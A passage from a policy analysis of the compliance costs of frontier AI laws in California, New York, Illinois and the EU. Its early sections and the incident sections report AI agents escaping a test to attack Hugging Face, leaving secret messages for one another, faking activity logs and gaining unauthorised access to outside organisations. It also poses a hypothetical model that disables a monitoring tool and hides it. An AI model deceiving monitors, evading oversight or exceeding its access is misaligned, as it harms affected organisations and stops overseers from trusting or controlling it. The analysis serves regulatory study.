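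The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, and it plainly fell outside most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. It is less clear whether the clause on deceptive models applied. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer's monitoring. The clause exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but, as the public broadcaster KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". The clause also requires the deception to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether this deception did. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, but the emergency office later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local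 that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The most serious known incidents of the year therefore created no filing costs for the companies under SB 53. OpenAI's spending on its own inquiry, and on giving METR and Redwood Research limited access to its systems, was not a cost of the law, and neither were the notices it sent to 100 outside organisations affected by its models. Duball reported those notices in October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

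Both developers and members of the public can submit incident reports, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The emergency office will send an annual report on them to the governor and the legislature. That report may contain little detail, because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, bars the office from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

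### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October and sued the company on 16 November. The suit could cost OpenAI far more than any fine for a missing document, but most of that cost is not attributable to SB 53.

The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision. Both are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the caption alone does not rule out a role for SB 53, but Bonta could have sued without it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Florida's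 attorney general had already brought a similar case in June. A developer would therefore face this kind of legal risk, and pay lawyers to manage it, even if California had never passed a frontier AI law.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims.

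The allegation about internal policies comes closest to SB 53, but the law penalises a company for breaking its published framework, not for breaking purely internal rules. The same facts could support a claim under SB 53 if the policies appear in the framework, but probably not if they appear only in internal manuals.

### Cheap compliance or weak compliance?

Low compliance costs help the case for the law only if companies are complying, and many of the coke plants in the pollution studies were not. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She did not accuse any particular company, and her remark is stronger evidence that the state cannot check compliance than that companies are breaking the law.

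Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted this difficulty in 2025, arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 mostly fit that prediction. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Bonta opened his investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the statute with ten principles of AI governance. It found only partial or vague alignment, because the law makes companies disclose their plans without verifying that they follow them.

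OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest case where low spending might reflect weak practice. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. If that is right, OpenAI arguably spent too little on monitoring, and an estimate based on its actual spending would understate the cost of adequate monitoring. However, SB 53 lets each company decide how much monitoring to promise, so poor monitoring is not necessarily a violation.

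The same freedom lets a company weaken its safety commitments under SB 53 if it publishes the change and gives a reason, although Bores and Anthropic predicted that these laws would stop companies from cutting back on safety. KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute, which rates nine leading AI companies, that many developers of frontier models were quietly weakening their commitments. Such changes make compliance cheaper over time but also reduce its benefit to the public.

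OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence that the burden is tolerable. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. A company struggling with the existing rules would be unlikely to ask for more. But OpenAI made the request a month after an embarrassing attack by its own models, and it may have wanted to repair its reputation or ensure that its rivals faced the same rules.

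Policy researchers have mostly judged the law's design favourably while pointing to its gaps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It takes this view even though Rinehart, who sharply criticised the draft RAISE Act, works at the same free-market institute. This assessment of the law's design does not establish what companies have spent.

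The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies then verify the claims. So far California has built much more of the trust than of the verification. Singer and the other writers want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. The answers could change the cost considerably, even if the legislature never amends the statute. (Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the state's emergency office, one has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

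From the autumn of 2026, the incremental cost of SB 53 also became harder to isolate. Duball reported that OpenAI and other developers had agreed to stronger internal oversight and independent audits under a nonbinding framework from the Trump administration. A company that hires auditors to honour that pledge will have better evidence of compliance with SB 53, but the auditors' fees should not be counted as a cost of the California law.

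California may soon require outside checks. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Several of these ideas resemble provisions that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047 or that legislators removed from SB 53. Adopting them would raise the cost of compliance, but it would also let someone outside the companies check whether the existing, cheaper requirements had been working.

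## Have New York's law and other state laws multiplied the burden?

The American Innovators Network warned in 2025 that a company operating nationwide might have to satisfy 50 different sets of rules. By December 2026 three states had enacted frontier AI laws, and only California's was in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both apply from 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much they add to compliance costs. A comparison of the three texts can still show how much of the work done for one law a developer can reuse for another.

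*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) counted more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. But only California and New York legislated on frontier models that year.

### What one document can cover

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the state's frontier AI act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act uses the same thresholds as the California and New York laws, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing one core template.

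| | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | Can a developer reuse its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Ten topics | Same ten topics | Similar topics, from 2028 | Yes |
| **Report on each new model** | System card accepted | System card accepted | System card accepted; summaries machine-readable | Yes |
| **Summary of internal-use risks** | Quarterly by default | Quarterly by default | Quarterly by default | Yes, but it files three times |
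| **Incident report** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two agencies | Mostly |
| **Whistleblower channel** | Required | No section in the act | Required | Yes |
| **Disclosure statement** | None | Every two years | Every year | Partly |
| **Share of the state's costs** | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Nothing to reuse |

Most of the writing goes into the safety framework and the model reports, and a developer can publish the same documents for California, New York and Illinois. The same quarterly summary goes to all three states, which makes twelve filings a year. A company that prefers another schedule can choose a reasonable one in California, but will need the agency's agreement in New York and Illinois.

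The disclosure statements are new work. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require a privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer need only list owners of 50% or more. Developers must file again whenever the information changes materially, so a start-up that keeps raising money might file much more often than every two years.

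Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, concluded in February that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption (a federal law displacing state laws on the same subject) had expected. They compared the California and New York laws but did not ask companies what they spent, and they wrote five months before Illinois acted.

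Lawyers' advice to their clients fits the finding. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, tells developers to review the frameworks and reports they prepared for California or New York and check that they are up to date. It does not tell them to write new ones, although law firms earn more when compliance is complicated.

In another law firm's guide, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork". Both views have some support. The states copied one another's documents, but New York added registration, a fee and a shorter deadline, and Illinois added the audit and a second agency for incident reports. A company that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of every duty, so its burden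 is no lighter when one state leaves a duty out. New York's lack of a whistleblower section, for example, does not reduce the work of a developer that already runs a reporting channel for California.

More states may pass similar laws. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that share the same core. If a fourth state copied that core without additions, a developer would have to make a few more filings a year. A state that wrote its own definition of a dangerous model could add a much larger burden.

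### One incident, four recipients

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a frontier developer discover that a model in internal use has disabled a monitoring tool and hidden the fact. They already have enough evidence to reasonably believe that this is a critical safety incident under all three laws.

The developer must report to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, Illinois's emergency management agency and Illinois's attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Its report to California's Office of Emergency Services is due by 16 March.

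New York and Illinois require the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can therefore write one report and send it to four offices. If writing the report takes 60 hours of staff time and each additional filing takes three, the total is 69 hours, compared with 240 if every office required a report written from scratch. These figures are guesses, but the patchwork argument is about the difference between the two totals.

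The shorter deadline probably costs a company more than filing extra copies of a report. Once New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline is useful mainly for corrections. The company has to pay to keep lawyers and engineers available to assess an incident over a weekend, even in a year without incidents. It may also send California a fuller account than it sent New York, and would then have to amend the earlier report or explain the difference.

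States can reach different decisions under nearly identical definitions. California's emergency office decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below its reporting threshold. New York's definition is almost word for word the same, but its new office could read the clause on deceptive models more broadly. A cautious company would then report similar events to every state, even those that did not require it.

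Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One filing could eventually be enough, but only if other states accept a shared report instead of requiring their own. New York's act lets its office share reports with other government bodies, but this does not release the developer from its duties elsewhere.

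### New York's preparations

New York is setting up an office to administer its law, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). She also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". DIGIT's explicit power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so a kill switch would probably need a new law.

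DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that the unit was hiring and that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, would lead it. Companies are presumably spending money to prepare, but none seems to have published how much.

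New York and Illinois both impose a pro rata fee on developers, require a disclosure statement and set a penalty of $1,000 a day. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), an accounting firm's comparison updated in August, attributes all three to Illinois alone. New York's are in section 1428 of the RAISE Act, which is part of the bill that KPMG cites as its source. A developer that relied on KPMG's table would miss a registration it will need to operate a frontier model in New York.

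New York does not seem to have published the size of its fee or an estimate of DIGIT's running costs. The act also does not specify what "pro rata" is proportional to, which could matter more than the size of DIGIT's budget.

For example, if DIGIT costs $5 million a year and five registered companies pay equal shares, each owes $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and more than the roughly $625,000 a year that SB 53 might add for a developer with an existing safety programme. If the shares are instead proportional to revenue, and the five companies earn $500 billion in total, the same company owes $5,000.

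The number of companies that will share the cost is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found that neither the act nor the state's announcement names a company that the act covers. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that register, so outsiders will be able to count them. The public will learn less about incidents, because the act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. DIGIT's first annual report, with anonymised totals, is due at the start of 2028.

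### The Illinois audit

Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence for the patchwork forecast, because neither California nor New York has one. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's framework requirements. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the duty begins.

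The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must cover any material deviations, the company's internal controls and the auditor's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

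Neither Morrison Foerster nor KPMG gives a price for an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company follows its own framework, and no official estimate seems to exist. The closest figure is The Future Society's 2023 estimate of about €410,000 for external evaluations of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but those evaluations test the model rather than the company's compliance.

As a rough estimate, five auditors working for 60 days would cost $900,000 at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day for an outside expert. This is 0.18% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and less than 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Adding it to the $625,000 estimate for SB 53 would more than double the total. The true figure could be several times higher, since few people have the required competence and several rich companies will want to hire them in the same year. The time staff spend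 answering the auditors' questions would add to the cost.

Not all of this cost would be new. OpenAI and other developers have already agreed to independent audits under the Trump administration's nonbinding framework, so a company that keeps that promise may only need to expand an audit it was already paying for. An audit for Illinois could also serve other states that later require one, because auditors would be examining the same document, the company's own framework.

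The audit may also create legal costs outside Illinois. If an auditor reports that a company departed from its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York can read the published summary, and both states' laws penalise such departures.

California also completed two AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026, joining Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a state-recognised system of auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale expects outside checks to become a bigger part of compliance, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. If California adds that requirement, the added burden will depend largely on whether it accepts the auditors that Illinois accepts. If the two states' standards differ, a developer could end up paying two firms to examine the same framework.

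### Federal preemption

The predicted burden of state laws became the main argument for having Congress or the president override them. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to limit regulatory fragmentation and what it calls "onerous and excessive" state laws. The US Chamber of Commerce had published its forecast of national job losses three weeks earlier.

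A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version does not mention it. Phillips-Robins and Singer took this as a sign that frontier laws were no longer the administration's main target. They also thought many companies were unlikely to lobby hard against transparency rules, because Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act was widely seen as a concession to the industry.

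Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, this one relies on pressure, such as the threat of withholding federal funds. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, though Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission has the authority to override state AI laws. According to Dunne, the order led several states to withdraw or narrow legislation, including Colorado, whose law on algorithmic discrimination was the basis of the Chamber's forecast. The order did not stop Illinois's legislation or New York's final amendment.

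The White House sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

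The draft might not make compliance cheaper. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Illinois requires one audit a year. At $900,000 each, two would cost $1.8 million a year. Dunne adds that a third party would have to assess a model before it reached the market, which could delay releases and so cost more than the audits. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but the three sets of frontier rules it would replace are already very similar.

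Supporters of preemption can still reasonably argue that a federal law could stop states from adding new requirements. Illinois added an audit requirement within months of the Carnegie finding, and other states could add different ones. But the burden that the order's supporters predicted has not yet appeared in the frontier laws.

All three state laws also let a state agency accept federal rules that are at least as strict, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules violates the state law if it breaks them. The option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers the framework and the audit. New York will still require a copy of each federal incident report. These clauses cannot save developers money until a suitable federal standard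 exists.

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, despite Trahan's role in writing it, and Congress has not enacted preemption. In late September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, which would be cheaper for them than either the draft or the state laws. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a bill that only displaces state rules will probably be harder to pass in 2027. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the December order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

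## Which companies signed the EU Code, which refused, and what followed?

Unlike California's law, the EU's Code is voluntary, so frontier developers' decisions about whether to sign it are some evidence of how burdensome they expect compliance to be. Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed one of the three chapters, Meta refused to sign any of it, and none of the best-known Chinese developers has signed.

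### Who is on the list

The European Commission listed 26 signatories of the whole Code on 4 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Those seven were still signatories in September 2026, but the Commission then listed only 21 companies. The middle column below describes an undated Commission list from between those dates.

| | 4 August 2025 | Undated | September 2026 |
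|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories of the whole Code** | 26 | 28 | 21 |
| **New since the previous list** | | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | AI Studio Delta |
| **Missing since the previous list** | | Re-AuditIA | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| **Safety and security chapter only** | xAI | xAI | xAI |

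Eighteen of the original 26 companies remain. The three newcomers are Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, the French open-source software company LINAGORA, and AI Studio Delta. (Re-inventa took the place of Re-AuditIA on the second list and may be the same business under a new name.)

The Commission gives no reason for the missing names. Some companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, according to the Commission's guidance. The Commission may also have removed some, because only companies that provide a general-purpose model, or might in future, can sign. None of the missing companies is a well-known developer of such models, which makes removal slightly more likely. However, the list had already shrunk to 21 names by 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and a company that did not want the AI Office to monitor it would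 have had a reason to leave by then. The missing names are weak evidence that the Code was too expensive, because nobody outside the Commission and the companies seems to know whether the companies left voluntarily.

TechInformed reported in 2025 that the first list contained no Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear on either of the later lists. They have the same legal duties as any other company for any model they put on the EU market.

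### Why Meta refused and others signed

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

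The complaint about scope has some support, because some outside experts also objected that the Code required more than the Act. If they are right, Meta can meet its legal duties with less work than a signatory does. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses to sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, without knowing in advance which ones the Commission will accept. Kaplan may have meant only that signatories would promise to follow loosely worded measures and could later disagree with the AI Office about what they had promised.

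Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which had 266 signatories in November, according to the European Commission (2026). That code also offers a recognised way to meet a duty in the AI Act, so Meta seems to accept the use of codes for compliance and to object to the contents of the Code it refused.

xAI accused the chapters it did not sign of "overreach", TechInformed reported. Those are the transparency and copyright chapters, which ask for much less work than the safety and security chapter that xAI accepted. If the amount of work had been its main concern, it would probably have made the opposite choice. It may have worried more about what the other two chapters would make it disclose about its training data, or stop it from collecting.

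Google signed despite reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. He still feared that the Act and the Code would slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe, according to Kroet in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Kaplan made a similar prediction, but his company made the opposite decision. A company can expect the rules to do damage and still think that signing is the least burdensome way to comply with them.

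Before the Code was ready, OpenAI said it would sign. It also asked California to treat signatories as compliant, which suggests that it hoped to satisfy several regulators with one set of documents. SB 53 did not adopt that proposal.

The chief executives of some European companies also criticised the drafting of the Code and said they needed more time to comply. Kaplan cited their concerns in his statement. The Commission ruled out a pause, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. The EU later postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which gave the companies part of what they wanted.

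### What signing buys

The European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Its guidance for signatories describes in more detail how compliance differs for companies that sign.

| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties under the AI Act** | The same | The same |
| **How it shows compliance** | Follows the Code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough |
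| **Supervision** | AI Office concentrates on whether the company follows the Code | AI Office may ask for information, and for access to models, more often |
| **Measures not finished soon after signing** | AI Office presumes good faith | No such promise |
| **Fines** | Commission takes the company's commitments into account | Same maximum, with no commitments to count in its favour |

A company that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for the chapters it signs. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

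The Commission suggests that a company that has not signed the Code carry out a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with those in the Code. Meta's lawyers would then have to study the document almost as closely as a signatory's do, and explain each difference. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm William Fry, called the Code something close to a baseline for proving compliance and suggested that it could create a two-tier system. Two of the firm's lawyers, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, questioned how voluntary the Code really was, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

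For the first year, the presumption of good faith gave signatories no extra protection from penalties, because the Commission could not fine any provider under these rules until 2 August 2026. (William Fry says the grace period ended in August 2025, when the duties began.) The presumption could matter more from now on if the Commission remains patient with signatories that are still improving their security or testing.

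Lower fines may be the more valuable benefit of signing. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as lighter scrutiny. But the Commission has not published a discount, so companies cannot calculate how much they would save.

Signatories also meet regularly with the regulator, the AI Office, in a Signatory Taskforce that it chairs. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* described the taskforce's purpose as helping providers carry out their commitments before enforcement began. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how it wanted companies to study the use of their models after release. It also went through a measure that requires signatories to let rights holders get information about their web crawlers, according to CADE's *Fourth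 GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Participants at the same meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies include in their safety frameworks so they can go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told participants to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A signatory that hears this in July can rewrite its clause before the AI Office examines it, while a company outside the group might not learn that its framework is a problem until it receives a formal request.

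### The first information requests

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, declined to name them. At the time, 22 companies had signed any part of the Code, so at least nine of the recipients had signed none of it. If the evaluation unit has to read all the answers, it has about one person per company.

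The requests covered two subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
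- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

The other questions were about copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received these, but it is unclear how many also received the questions about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Many developers had published only brief summaries or none. That does not always mean they broke the law, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

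Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler thinks the AI Office now expects a provider to have worked out whether its models count as general-purpose or as systemic risks, drafted its documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to meet its three chapters. Mätzler's firm sells help with this work, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but it also sees the requests its clients receive.

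The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a company beforehand. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These should make breaches easier to find, and companies will have to spend time answering complaints against them, even mistaken ones.

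### Questions about the summer's incidents

OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Euractiv reported. The company did not file a report in California, whose emergency office had decided that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

The Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks. On 1 September Virkkunen said she was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

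According to the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission was publicly demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October. Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin the following week. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had already read documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The safety questions sent in August covered the same subjects, so some of these reports may describe the same requests.

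In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

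Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt may be that its duties apply to models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents were running in a test. If the Act does not cover the incidents, the companies are answering questions that the Commission could not enforce in court, though they would still have to pay the lawyers and engineers who write the answers.

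The Commission does not seem to have gone beyond asking questions. In November, The Future Society, two other advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers published an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They urged EU leaders to follow up those questions with the remaining steps, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They would have had little reason to ask for this if the Commission had already fined a provider or removed a model.

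### Has the AI Office treated signatories more gently?

The Commission told companies they might face more requests if they did not sign the Code. So far, the two companies it has questioned most publicly, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the full Code.

Meta is the natural comparison because it refused to sign and also disclosed a security incident in the summer of 2026. In August, Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none answered immediately. If Meta received no questions about its incident, refusing the Code has burdened it less than the Commission warned, but if it received more questions than OpenAI did, the warning was accurate. The Commission could settle this by publishing the number of requests it sent to each company.

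The incidents also differed in seriousness. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and any regulator would have asked about that whether or not OpenAI had signed the Code. Signing may still have spared OpenAI some routine questions.

There is one hint that good relations with the AI Office save work. Virkkunen said that the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in very close contact with some of them in recent months. Signatories meet the AI Office in the taskforce, so they probably had more of this contact than other providers. But she did not mention the Code as a reason, and companies that did not sign it could also have talked to the Commission.

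The copyright requests seem to have gone to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered the informal questions, regardless of what they thought of the Code.

### What does a signature show about cost?

A company's signature shows that it expected signing to be less of a burden than refusing. The total burden could still be high, because the company has to comply with the Act either way.

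Suppose a company spends €10 million a year meeting the Act's duties by its own methods. If it refuses the Code, it also spends €500,000 explaining those methods to the Commission and €1 million answering additional requests, for a total of €11.5 million. If the Code adds €1 million of measures the company would not otherwise take, signing costs €11 million, so the company signs. It would also sign if the Act's duties cost €100 million, because signing would still save €500,000. If the Code's additional measures cost €3 million, the company would refuse, even though the Act's duties had not become more expensive.

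Google and Meta could therefore agree about the cost of the Act and still make opposite choices. Meta might expect the Code's additional measures to be more expensive for its business, or expect to handle additional requests cheaply. Neither decision is much evidence of the size of the €10 million.

The number of signatures also overstates how many companies accepted the expensive part of the Code, the safety and security chapter, which matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The other companies' signatures therefore don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic spends on compliance.

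Actual spending would be better evidence, but the Commission's guidance for signatories contains no cost figures, either for following the Code or for the alternatives. The cost of answering the AI Office is easier to guess. A request that occupied five lawyers paid $250,000 a year and five researchers paid $500,000 a year for four weeks would cost about $290,000. Five extra requests a year would cost a company that refused the Code about $1.4 million, or 0.007% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the extra requests would make no visible difference to the accounts of a company of Meta's size. These estimates rest on guesses about staffing and leave out the cost of giving the AI Office access to a model for an evaluation.

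### Insurance and broken promises

Some companies may have signed mainly to reduce their risk of being fined. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If signing cut its chance of paying that fine by one percentage point a year, it would save an expected €3 million a year, enough to pay for the additional measures in the example above. A company can also withdraw from the Code at any time, although a well-known company that did so would attract attention.

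The insurance motive would explain why Google signed a document it publicly criticised. It also fits OpenAI, which wanted its signature to count in California. It fits Meta less well, because Meta has as much to lose from a fine based on turnover as its rivals. Meta may have thought the Commission unlikely to impose the maximum, or judged that promising measures beyond the Act would give the AI Office more grounds to find fault with it.

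A company that signs the Code only as insurance has a reason to do the minimum afterwards. Under the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to secure those models properly. A year later, the AI Office was asking companies about both subjects, and it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures about their incidents insufficient. This does not prove that either company broke its commitments, because a regulator may ask for details from a company that has kept them all, and a company with good security can still have an accident.

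This is hard to settle because, according to the open letter, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computation a company used and how its models performed in evaluations. At present, a company that promises a thorough evaluation but does a thin one would spend less than an honest signatory of the Code, and the AI Office might not notice until something went wrong.

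## Did companies leave or withhold products?

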